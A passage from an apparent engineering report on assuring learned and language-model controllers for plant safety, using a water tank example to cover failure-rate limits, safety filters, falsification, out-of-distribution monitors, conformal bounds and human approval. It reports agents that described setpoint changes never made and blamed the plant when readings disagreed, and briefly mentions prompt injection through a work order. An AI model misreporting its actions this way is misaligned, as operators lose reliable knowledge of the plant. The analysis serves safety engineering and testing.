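overflows per year = demands per year × PFD.

At one demand in ten years, this gives 0.00066 overflows a year, or one in about 1,500 years. If a new controller causes one demand a year, overflows become ten times as frequent, at 0.0066 a year or one in about 150 years, even though the trip has not changed.

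When a failure of ordinary control could start the dangerous sequence, IEC 61511, like HSE, does not let designers assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year, Ed Marszal says in a podcast by Kenexis, where he is chief executive. He has served on the American committee for the standard since 1994. A designer who wants to claim a lower rate has to build and manage the control loop as a safety system.

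Marszal considers the figure very pessimistic for conventional loops, since it implies that a small plant with 100 of them would have ten dangerous failures a year. He defends it partly because companies often change ordinary control loops without a formal review, which makes human error more likely. But his view is based on experience with conventional control, not neural networks.

The figure restricts how low a failure rate designers may assume, but it does not justify assuming 0.1 a year for every controller. According to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the real rate may be worse. A network that causes one demand a year has about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, eleven times the limit. If the designers enter 0.1 a year out of habit, they will calculate one overflow every 1,500 years when the true interval is 150 years.

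Suppose the utility can tolerate one overflow in 1,000 years. An independent monitor with the maximum credit can make up for a poor controller, but not one that fails too often.

| Dangerous errors by the controller | Reduction by the monitor | Demands on the trip | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | None | 1 in 10 years | About 1,500 years |
| 1 a year | None | 1 a year | About 150 years |
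| 1 a year | Factor of 10 | 1 in 10 years | About 1,500 years |
| 10 a year | Factor of 10 | 1 a year | About 150 years |

A controller can also raise the risk without making any errors. Risk calculations sometimes take credit for normal operating habits, such as keeping a tank well below its rim. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* urges caution here, because such habits can change without anyone revisiting the calculation. A learned controller that fills the tank whenever electricity is cheap would make this kind of unreviewed change. If the old controller kept the water above 4 m for 5% of the time and the new one does so for 50%, the tank is ten times as likely to be nearly full when some other cause produces a surge of inflow.

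### Controllers that come to rely on the filter

Engineers can include the filter during training, so that the network doesn't cause accidents while it learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this doesn't have to interfere with learning, although many researchers expected it to. If the filter prevents every violation of the safety limits and restricts the network no more than necessary, standard training converges to the best policy that respects those limits, even if the network has no information about the filter.

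That result applies to the network and the filter together, and the network may be dangerous without the filter. Suppose training rewards a high water level, and the barrier filter is always on. One network learns to follow the filter's limit as the tank fills. Another learns to command a fully open valve at all times, which the filter reduces to the same limit. Both produce the same water level and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first. If a technician later bypasses the filter for maintenance, the second network keeps the valve fully open until the water reaches the trip level.

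Operators can develop a similar dependence. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns about people who start to use an "assist" function, such as an alarm near the end of filling, as their cue to act. Analysts who credit both the operator and the alarm would then count one safeguard twice. They could make the same error by crediting both a network and its filter.

Engineers can discourage this reliance by penalizing the network during training whenever the filter changes a command. They can also run the trained network in simulation with the filter off to see how often it would cause an accident. At the plant, they can log every override to see whether reliance is growing. Malik treats frequent blocking as a sign that the network is poorly matched to the limits. In the tests with a lost line, the shield blocked roughly one action in seven, so a good part of the control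 came from the shield.

### Overrides that move the danger elsewhere

A monitor usually checks limits only on the equipment it protects, so an override that satisfies those limits can still harm connected equipment. Suppose a second tank of the same size stands upstream and receives a steady 0.5 m³/s, all of which normally flows on to the first tank. When the monitor on the first tank closes the inlet valve, the upstream tank rises 25 cm during the 10 s the valve takes to close, then 5 cm every second. If its water level was 60 cm below the rim when the valve started to move, it overflows 17 s later.

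A barrier filter that closes the valve gradually would give the upstream controller more time to respond. The engineers could also add the upstream level to the monitor's conditions, but if both tanks are nearly full, no position of the valve between them is safe for both. The backup then needs another action, such as stopping the supply pump.

A safety override that protects one site can endanger the grid when many sites trigger it at once. In the Iberian blackout, protective disconnections raised the voltage for the generators that remained, which caused more disconnections. Learned controllers that share the same safety layer could repeat this pattern. If one supplier installs the same monitor at 500 battery sites that each draw 2 MW from the grid, a voltage spike could make them all disconnect. Each disconnection protects a battery, but together they remove 1,000 MW of demand at once,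 which can push the voltage even higher.

Grid operators could require different delays at different sites, or a backup that holds the last safe output for a few seconds before disconnecting. They would have to test those settings on a model of the whole grid, because an engineer at one site doesn't know how the other 499 sites will respond.

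## What can testing and monitoring show?

How often the tank overflows depends partly on how often the learned controller places a demand on the trip. The utility can estimate that rate only by running the controller and counting its errors. Engineers therefore start by running it where mistakes are harmless and give it more authority as evidence accumulates. After that, they need to monitor whether the plant still resembles the one they tested.

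### From simulation to full operation

In simulation, the network controls a mathematical model of the tank. Engineers can jam the valve thousands of times without spilling any water, and they can find bad decisions in any situation the model reproduces. Before moving on, they should search deliberately for failures and compare the model with recordings from the real tank.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real PLC runs the network while a computer simulates the tank and supplies the electrical signals that the sensors would send. This can expose a badly converted weight table, a wrongly scaled level signal, or a network that needs 1.2 s to compute a command due every second. The PLC is ready for the plant when its commands match those from the simulation within a set tolerance, it meets every deadline, and it responds correctly to a cut sensor wire and a restart.

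In shadow operation, the network reads the plant's live sensors and computes commands, but the old controller still moves the valve. Engineers learn how the network responds to real noise and missing data, but not what its commands would do to the plant. For the network that opens the valve to 22% instead of 20%, the shadow log would show only a difference of 2 percentage points, which looks harmless because the old controller is holding the level. If that network were in control, it would slowly fill the tank until the trip acted. Engineers should therefore replay every large disagreement in the simulator with the network in charge. They should also base the trial's length on the conditions it has covered, such as quiet nights and burst mains, rather than on a number of weeks.

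In a limited-authority trial, the network moves the real valve, but only within narrow limits and with staff ready to take over. If the PLC caps the valve opening at 40%, water at minimum outflow takes 100 s instead of 25 s to rise from 4.0 m to the rim. The cap also stops the tank from refilling when customers draw more than 0.2 m³/s, so the trial has to run when demand is low and provides no evidence about how the network behaves when demand is high.

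Some faults can't appear before this stage. Suppose the valve sticks slightly and ignores any change smaller than 3 percentage points. A network that makes 1-point corrections gets no response until several have added up, and then the valve jumps and the level starts to swing. A simulator with a smooth valve doesn't reproduce this, and in shadow operation the valve never receives the commands. Having operators type in the recommendations they accept, as at the ENEOS Materials column, is a useful intermediate step because the plant responds to the commands but a person checks each one.

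Full operation should wait until the tank has responded as the simulator predicted, blocked commands and trips have been no more frequent than the safety calculation assumes, and staff have practised taking over. Full operation adds exposure to rare events and wear. The utility should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the network's authority, for example two trips in a month, because that decision is harder once it has budgeted for the savings.

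### Searching for a failing run

Random testing picks the conditions of each run at random and records whether the controller passes or fails. If one combination of conditions in 10,000 makes the tank overflow, 1,000 random runs have a 90% chance of missing it.

Falsification is a directed search for a failing run. After each run, software calculates a robustness value, which is the margin by which the run met the requirement. For the tank,

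robustness = 5.0 − highest level during the run,

and a negative value means an overflow. In a random test, runs that peak at 4.1 m and 4.9 m both count simply as passes. A falsifier takes the 4.9 m run, changes it a little, perhaps by making the outflow drop ten seconds earlier, and keeps the changes that raise the peak.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 s. Ten numbers define a run, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 s, which gives a robustness, or margin below the limit, of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the rule. Random sampling never found a violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500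 simulations each. FReaK, a tool that directs its search towards violations, needed 4.8 simulations on average to find one.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of a yearly competition for falsification tools, includes a simulated steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second, while the input varies only between 3.99 and 4.01. Random sampling again found no violation in ten attempts. FReaK found one in each of its ten attempts, after 45.1 simulations on average. It fits a simpler model to the earlier runs, calculates which input would come closest to a violation in that model, and tries this input on the full simulator.

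Directed search isn't always faster than random sampling. On a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, random sampling needed 39 simulations on average to find a failure, while a directed tool called ForeSee needed 73. Random sampling finds failures quickly when they are common. A tool built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues uses a language model to propose each simulation. For six of 21 requirements, it found a violation on the first simulation in every attempt, apparently because input names such as "throttle" helped the model. It never found a violation for the condenser, though it had only 100 simulations per attempt instead of 1,500.

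A search for failures can also get stuck around a run that nearly fails. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a method that addresses this problem for neural controllers. It picks starting signals partly by how much of the system's behaviour they cover over time, then makes small changes to each one.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines falsification with reachability analysis. It analyses hand-written control programs and models the plant with a neural network. One of the programs controls a water tank and has four branches, including one that fills the tank at low levels and one that drains it at high levels. Over ten cycles, the program could follow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of branches. RampoNN calculates the range of robustness values for a whole group of sequences at once and discards the group if the entire range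 is positive. It passes the remaining sequences to S-TaLiRo, an established falsifier.

Each method had three hours per run. In the second test case, a car engine with more than ten state variables, only RampoNN found the faults that take ten cycles to develop, while S-TaLiRo on its own ran out of time. Tsujio and colleagues report that their method cut the time to find faults by up to 98%. The discarded groups are safe only if the plant model's error stays within its assumed bound, and the falsifier can still miss failures in the groups that remain.

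Failures may be harder to find in learned controllers than in conventional ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used S-TaLiRo to search for requirement violations in a fuel-control system, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, each with a conventional and a learned controller. They ran 30 searches of up to 300 simulations each. On average, 26 of the 30 found a violation with conventional control and 18 with learned control. These counts can't rule out that the learned controllers were simply safer. In the condenser, conventional control failed in all 30 searches after an average of 0.2 s, which suggests that almost any input would have caused a failure. The learned versions took 59 to 86 s, but some of that may be the extra time it takes to simulate a neural network. The paper is also inconsistent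 about how many of the eight requirements each type of controller broke (seven and five in the text, eight and six in a table), so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A search that finds no faults in a controller is convincing only if the search is good at finding them. Engineers can check this by planting known faults in the simulated controller. If the search finds 19 of 20 planted faults, finding none in the real controller is useful evidence of safety, but if it finds only four, the same result is very weak evidence.

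### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Falsification shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because it searches for dangerous conditions. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need test runs in which conditions occur as often as they do in the plant.

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

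e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / N, or about 3/N.

The utility needs 3 million failure-free hours, or about 342 years, to show a rate below one failure in a million hours, the weakest SIL 2 requirement for a continuous function. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.74 million hours, or 541 years. Four years of operation at the ENEOS Materials column give an upper bound of 0.75 failures a year (3 ÷ 4 years), even if nobody missed a dangerous failure. That bound is more than eight times HSE's limit for ordinary control.

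*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, concludes that statistical testing of such software takes impractically long. Extrapolating from a falling error rate during development doesn't solve the problem, and neither does running several separately written versions. The reliability calculation for multiple versions assumes that they fail independently, which experiments can't confirm at the low failure rates required. The same objection applies to two networks trained on the same records.

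*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one case, though probably not in every case. Testing can certainly verify modest targets. If a safety function acts only on demand, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 3/n after n demands without a failure. Three hundred realistic tests without a failure would therefore show a PFD below about 0.01, and at 15 minutes each they would take 75 hours. Showing a PFD below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 such tests.

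The bound also assumes that test conditions match operating conditions. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) warns that, given how such models fail, a pass rate on representative tests isn't enough to establish a failure rate. Edge-case tests strengthen the safety argument, as does evidence that measures during operation keep the model's errors from causing dangerous failures.

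### Shortening the test

Operating hours add up faster across many identical units. A thousand tanks with the same controller reach 3 million hours in 125 days. The utility then has to assume that the tanks and their conditions are similar enough to pool, that failures strike them independently, and that every operator reports every failure. If all the tanks are in one region and the winter is mild, the data won't show how the controller performs in a hard frost. Each tank also runs for only 3,000 hours, so a fault that appears only after 5,000 hours would go unnoticed and then affect all the tanks within days of each other.

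A simulator running at 1,000 times real speed on each of 100 computers covers 3 million hours of operation in 30 hours. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated tank.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the test than in reality. To correct for this, each failure counts only as

weight = probability of the conditions in the plant / probability in the test.

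For the tank, the dangerous condition might be a sudden fall in outflow while the inlet is fully open. If that happens in one hour in 1,000 but the engineers simulate it in every hour, each failure has a weight of 0.001. After 5,000 simulated hours without an overflow, the bound for such hours is 3/5,000, or 0.0006. Multiplying by the weight gives a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which meets the target with 5,000 simulated hours instead of 3 million.

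This saving depends on two assumptions. The engineers must know how often the outflow falls like this, because if it happens in one hour in 100, the bound is ten times higher. They must also know that the controller is safe in all the other hours, which this test left out. Testing those hours just as strictly by random sampling would again take about 3 million hours. Importance sampling therefore works best for a danger that engineers already understand, and falsification can help them find such dangers.

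### When the plant differs from the simulator

Engineers can measure part of the gap between simulator and plant by feeding a week of recorded valve commands and outflows into the simulator and comparing the simulated level with the recorded one. A good match is evidence only for the conditions that occurred that week. If the valve never had to close from fully open, the comparison does not test how well the simulator models that movement.

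They can also include the plant's properties in the search. Take a controller that starts to close a fully open valve when the level reads 4.25 m, at minimum outflow. If the valve needs T seconds to close, the water peaks at

4.33 + 0.016T metres.

At the nominal closing time T of 10 s, the peak is 4.49 m. A falsifier that can vary T will find that any value above 10.6 s sets off the trip. The utility learns that its controller has almost no margin for wear, and technicians can use a stopwatch to check the closing time against this limit.

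Sensors can also drift over time. In the same example, a level sensor that reads 2 cm low raises the peak to 4.51 m. ISO/IEC lists drift among the problems of verifying AI systems, alongside limited test coverage. Drift is hard to detect because each reading looks normal. Comparing the controller's level sensor with the trip's will reveal drift if only one of them is affected, but not if both drift together, for example because the same dirt builds up on them.

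### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A network computes a command for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. The simplest monitor checks whether each reading is within the range in the training data, but this misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose the tank's network also receives a forecast of demand, which normally rises and falls with the outflow. If a main bursts at night, the outflow is high while the forecast is low. The monitor misses this because each value is within its usual range, even though the combination is unfamiliar.

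A better monitor measures how far a whole set of readings x is from the training average μ, taking into account how the readings usually vary together. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

and Σ is the table of variances and covariances in the training data. If outflow and forecast have a correlation of 0.9 and are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is 1.5. If the outflow is 1.5 above and the forecast 1.5 below, d is 6.7. An alarm limit of 4 would catch the burst main and ignore the busy afternoon.

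Another method, used in the controller of the commercial cooling plants, is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

Either monitor can miss a danger that doesn't show in the inputs, such as a worn valve or a level sensor stuck at a plausible value. False alarms are also a problem. A monitor that checks every second and is wrong once in 1,000 checks raises about 86 false alarms a day, and if each one hands control to a backup, the network will hardly ever run. Engineers can raise the limit to reduce false alarms, but this also lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

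### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a model's next error by ranking its past ones. With 999 past errors, for example, the bound might be the 990th smallest. The next error can exceed that bound only if it is among the ten largest of the 1,000. If all 1,000 arose under the same conditions, the next error is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the bound is at most 1%. The method is attractive for learned models because this argument requires no theory of the network or the plant.

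When conditions change, the positions are no longer equally likely. Suppose a model forecasts the tank's level, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The 99% bound is then about 2.6 cm. If a worn valve doubles the standard deviation to 2 cm, about 20% of new errors exceed that bound. The software still displays "99%" because the calculation doesn't use the state of the valve.

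The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. A model could stay within its bound throughout ordinary hours and exceed it 10% of the time during storms. If storms make up a tenth of all hours, the average is 1%, but the misses all come when they are most dangerous. Engineers can calibrate a separate bound for storms if they have enough storm data, but they often don't.

Some versions of the method widen the bound after each miss and narrow it again after a run of successes. This brings the long-run miss rate back towards 1%, but only after the misses have occurred. The misses can also serve as an alarm. If a 99% bound failed for ten of the last 100 forecasts, something has almost certainly changed, and the utility can switch control away from the network before anyone knows the cause.

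### Which changes void earlier evidence?

Some evidence survives a change to the plant or the controller, depending on what the evidence was about.

| Change | Evidence that it voids | Evidence that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Any retraining of the network | Proofs and tests of the old weights, the shadow trial and the count of failure-free hours | Proofs about the trip logic and the control envelope |
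| A valve slower than the tests assumed | Simulations, closed-loop proofs and the override's switching point | Proofs about the network's commands alone |
| A level sensor with a different range or delay | Tests of scaling and timing, and closed-loop results that used the old delay | Proofs about the network for the same scaled inputs |
| A new PLC or code converter | Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Simulations, if the new commands match the old ones |
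| A lower minimum outflow | Closed-loop proofs, failure-rate estimates and conformal bounds | Tests of the PLC's scaling and timing |
| Wider limits on the network's authority | The claim that the trial covered the permitted range | Results within the old limits |

Small changes to the controller need the same testing as large ones. Tsujio and colleagues show why with their engine program, which had to keep either the speed below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 revolutions a minute. RampoNN found a violation in the first version in 40 s. The developer added a branch that acted above 80 mph, which fixed that fault but created a new one in the switch between the two branches. RampoNN found the new fault in about a minute, but the second version would have passed if the developer had only repeated the run that exposed the first fault. RampoNN searched the third version for 17 minutes and found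 no violation.

Engineers should keep every failing run as a permanent test, since repeating it takes seconds, but they also need to search for new failures after each change. This search matters more for a network than for the engine program, where the developer could see which lines were new. Retraining can alter the network's response to every input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining.

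Failure-free hours are the hardest evidence to replace after retraining. A network that the utility retrains every month never accumulates more than about 730 hours of operation. Even with no failures in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/730 an hour, or 36 failures a year. The utility can retrain less often, or it can base the safety case on the trip and on proofs that don't depend on the weights.

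## What changes when the controller is a language-model agent?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools. A utility could use one on the tank in three ways. The agent could write the PLC program that controls the inlet. It could choose setpoints or procedures, such as a target level of 3.5 m for the night, while a conventional control loop operates the valve. Or it could operate the equipment directly, calling one tool to read the level and another to close the inlet. Engineers could spend weeks checking a program before installing it, but a setpoint or command takes effect within seconds, so its checks have to run automatically every time.

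### Why the earlier proofs do not carry over

A proof about the tank's small network covers a box of readings, such as levels from 4.25 to 5.0 m and outflows from 0.1 to 0.5 m³/s. An agent instead reads text, such as the roughly 45,000-character description of one air-handling plant that Joo and Kim (2026) gave their agents in *Narrow and Deep*. Nobody can write limits that pick out all the texts describing a nearly full tank, so an engineer can't state the set X that a verifier needs. Text can also carry instructions. CISA lists prompt injection among the risks, and on the tank a sentence in a work order could change the agent's next command.

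CISA notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different commands. Even with the randomness switched off, rewording an alarm may change the command.

Size is another obstacle. The tank's network has 4,481 weights and biases, while the models in recent plant experiments have between 3 billion and about 750 billion. Even the image classifier in the 2026 verification competition, with 138 million parameters, was far smaller than those models.

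Agents are also slow. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) reports average decision times of 8 to 405 s, depending on the model and on how its proposals were checked. Even in 8 s, the tank's water can rise 32 cm, so an agent can't replace its control loop, let alone its trip.

Finally, the supplier may change the model. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that the names they used to call commercial models identify a service, not a fixed set of weights. An update voids earlier tests, as retraining does, but the utility may not know it has happened. Running a model with published weights on local computers avoids this. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such an arrangement for PLC programming in their own companies, chosen mainly to keep engineering data confidential.

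### Checking generated controller code

These obstacles disappear once an agent has written a program, because the program is short, fixed and separate from the model. The reference programs in Chen and colleagues' tests have a median length of 29 lines. Engineers can compile and model-check such a program as they would one written by a person.

Two early systems used these checks. LLM4PLC sent the language model errors from a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, and an engineer guided the corrections. Agents4PLC divided planning, coding, debugging and formal validation among several agents. Tu and colleagues compared both with their own system, SemaPLC, on 117 small programs with seven language models. On average, 30% of LLM4PLC's programs passed, compared with 64% for Agents4PLC and 73% for SemaPLC. The highest pass rate was 82%, for SemaPLC with GPT-5.5.

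A program passes in this comparison if a model checker proves at least 80% of its requirements. A tank program with five requirements could therefore pass even if it left the inlet open above 4.5 m. But a requirement also counts as failed if the model checker reaches no verdict on it. In a separate batch of programs, the tool reached no verdict on any of the 174 requirements for programs with timers. The tank's diagnostic would be a program with a timer, since it reports an error if the valve hasn't closed after 12 s.

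The requirements also needed repair. Tu and colleagues revised 53 of the 117 tasks to fix faults such as wrong constants, contradictions and requirements that any program would satisfy. Proving a requirement of the last kind provides no evidence that a program is safe, however good the model checker is.

Fitting code into an existing plant program was harder. On 65 such tasks, SemaPLC scored 52 out of 100 for matching a reference program's outputs, while the best earlier system scored 31. In one task from a coking refinery, a flow controller had to use a value of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. The agent corrected it after a test on the running program revealed the error. SemaPLC discards all earlier test results after every edit.

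Chen and colleagues ran generated programs alongside reference programs and compared all outputs after every PLC cycle. Across eight models and four code-generation methods, 84% of programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. The methods included versions of LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC without their formal checks, so the results are weak evidence about the complete systems.

Many of the errors were temporary. In one program, a register shifted its bits in the wrong order, and a reset two cycles later hid the mistake. Checking only the last cycle would have missed 98 of 157 faulty programs. On the tank, a fault like this could briefly reopen the inlet valve during a reset and leave it closed again by the end of the test.

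An agent's own tests provide weaker evidence than these comparisons. Chen and colleagues built a system that writes five programs and picks one using tests written by the same model. This raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%, but if the model misinterprets a requirement, its tests may contain the same mistake. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o, an older model. It accepted 75 programs as finished, six of which failed the cycle-by-cycle comparison.

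For the tank's trip, the engineers should therefore write the formal requirement themselves and have a model checker prove that the program meets it for every input. The proof is equally good whoever wrote the program. The time saved can still be large. Tu and colleagues cite reports from several internal projects at the robot maker KUKA that PLC development time fell by 45%.

### Confining the agent's commands

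Engineers can't list everything an agent might write, but they can list everything the plant will accept. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant, an agent can change the setpoint of a control loop, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can't write directly to a valve, alter a trip level or bypass a safety function. A similar list for the tank might look like this:

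| Command | Limits | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Set the target level | 2.0 to 4.2 m, by at most 0.2 m every 10 minutes | The two level sensors agree within 5 cm |
| Close the inlet | None | None |
| Close the outlet for a leak test | At most 10 minutes | The inlet is confirmed shut |
| No action | None | None |

Joo and Kim used such a filter on a real plant. The filter checks whether the run allows a change to that setpoint, whether the new value is in range, and whether a person has changed anything recently. It then limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and requires a wait between changes. If a command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back and records it. The same code runs whichever model is in use, so engineers can test or model-check it once. If they have proved the tank's conventional loop safe for every permitted sequence of target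 levels, that proof holds for an agent too.

A permitted command can still make a fault worse. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, the agent lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained the drum faster. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that separate software also check each proposal against plant rules or a simulation. The design in *From Detection to Action* (2026) adds a safe fallback for when no proposal passes.

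### Agents running plants

Vyas and Mercangöz tested how much such checks help. Their plant has 11 independent safety functions and a reactor that feeds a distillation column. In each of 20 scenarios, they introduced one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with an agent that acted mainly when a new alarm or pump failure occurred.

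| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The checks made little difference to the three larger models. The rules helped the smallest one most, perhaps because filling in the required record helped it produce a usable command. When GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes instead, it stopped the plant nine times without a check, 11 times with the second call, and five times each with the simulation and the rules. An agent that acts more often has more chances to do harm, and a second call to the same model is a poor safeguard.

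These figures come from one run per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be chance. The simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. The plant's clock also stopped while the agent worked. All four models are small by current standards, but the somewhat larger GPT-5 mini also proposed drawing more liquid from a draining drum in several follow-up trials, even when it had the relevant information.

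Most of the stops were trips, so fewer stops meant fewer demands on the safety functions. But every scenario began with a fault, so the results don't measure how many extra demands an agent would create during months of ordinary operation, when the best action is usually to do nothing.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) included some scenarios of that sort. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, simulated the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant. Basic control kept the plant within its limits in 24 of 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet 5 choosing setpoints and protective components, the plant stayed within them in all 39, including the 15 that needed no intervention. The result was the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which cost about 7 cents a run instead of $2.32.

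Separate software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for changes to setpoints or control structure, against a simulation. In one run with less time for reasoning, Sonnet 5 diagnosed a sticking valve when the real cause was the feed composition. All the actions it took passed the checks, but the plant still tripped.

Joo and Kim's experiment used a real plant that dries air for a test chamber in South Korea. The agents had to change one setpoint to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it. Most runs used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. The filter refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen of the refused commands were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The test's design partly explains the refusal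 rate, because nobody told the agents which setpoint they could use.

More worryingly, agents in at least four runs described setpoint changes that had never happened. One agent sent no command for over three hours while its responses described five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When readings twice showed that the setpoint hadn't moved, its responses attributed the difference to the plant. The filter couldn't prevent this because there was no command to refuse.

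None of these three experiments involved a power grid, where slow decisions would often be the main obstacle. In the 2025 blackout, the Iberian grid lost its last link to the rest of Europe 27 s after the first major trip. GPT-5 nano with rule checks averaged 28 s per decision.

### One command: close the inlet

Suppose the utility wants to test the tank for leaks. The agent must close the inlet and then the outlet. The water level is steady at 3.0 m, with the inlet 40% open and an outflow of 0.2 m³/s. The agent commands the inlet to close, and four pieces of evidence might follow.

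| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's text: "The inlet is closed" | The model produced this sentence | The agent may have sent no command |
| The tool's return code: "success" | The PLC accepted the command | The valve may not have moved |
| A switch on the valve: closed | The part carrying the switch has moved | The shaft may have snapped, or water may enter through a bypass |
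| The measured level: falling by 2 cm/s | More water is leaving than entering, by the expected amount | A change in outflow can hide water that still enters |

If the valve works, it closes in 4 s, during which the water level falls 4 cm. The level then falls at 2 cm/s. With the 2 s signal delay, the sensor should show about 2.76 m after 16 s. If the valve has stuck at 40%, the sensor will still show 3.00 m.

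If the agent relies on the return code and closes the outlet at once, a stuck valve leaves 0.2 m³/s flowing into a tank that can't drain. The water passes the trip level after about 75 s and overflows after about 100 s. The trip can't prevent this, because it acts through the same stuck valve. Waiting 16 s before the next step avoids the danger and has almost no downside.

The PLC should therefore not close the outlet until the switch reads closed and the level has fallen by the expected amount. It also needs a flow meter on the outlet, because the expected fall depends on how much water customers are drawing. Requiring the level to fall, rather than just to be low, also guards against a frozen level sensor. A sensor stuck at 3.0 m would satisfy a rule that the water must be below 4.5 m, but it would fail this one.

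This confirmation has to come from instruments and ordinary code, not from the agent's summary of them. An operator's display alone cannot confirm the plant's state either. Booz Allen's October 2026 laboratory tests, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, are further evidence of this.

If the agent doesn't receive confirmation of a command, it may send the command again. Repeating "close the inlet" is harmless, but repeating "open the inlet by 10 points" could open it by 20 if the first command worked. Commands should therefore give a final position or value rather than a change.

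Some next steps require more than this evidence. For example, before a technician climbs into the tank, someone has to lock the inlet shut by hand so that no later command, from the agent or anyone else, can open it.

### Can a person approve each action?

CISA advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop. The protection that person adds depends first on how much time they have. Suppose the tank's inlet opens fully by mistake when the level is 3.0 m and the outflow is at its minimum. The valve must start to close within 33.5 s to avoid a trip. The level signal takes 2 s and an agent like the rule-checked GPT-5 nano takes about 28 s, so the operator has about 3.5 s to read and approve the proposal.

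Slower plants give the operator time to make a real decision. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, the plant tripped about 7 minutes later. In a separate test, their monitoring software took 2 minutes to confirm this fault. If the agent then took half a minute, the operator would have more than 4 minutes to decide. Other faults took up to 3 hours to cause a trip.

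The operator also needs a better basis for judgment than the agent's explanation. In Joo and Kim's runs with GLM-5.2, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims had no support in the evidence then available. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. An approval screen should take its readings directly from the control system and show how the level is likely to change with and without the proposed command. If the operator doesn't respond, the conventional loop should keep running.

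Keeping the operator attentive is harder. If an agent makes a proposal every five minutes, the operator has to review 144 of them in a 12-hour shift. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the operator sees a wrong one about once in seven shifts, after approving hundreds of good ones. CISA warns that reliance on AI reduces people's awareness of the plant, and that false alarms add to their mental load. A more accurate agent makes the problem worse, because operators have less reason to look for errors that rarely occur.

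A utility could ask operators to approve only consequential commands, such as closing the outlet, and let the filter handle small setpoint changes. It could also measure how well approval works by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong proposal that can't reach the plant. If operators reject 12 of 20, approval removes about 60% of such errors. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs by other means, including separate sensors and their own senses. Research on proposed actions is inconclusive so far. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging whether an agent's proposals are acceptable, explicitly leaves open whether it is adequate for the people who would use it.

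### Start-ups and fault diagnosis

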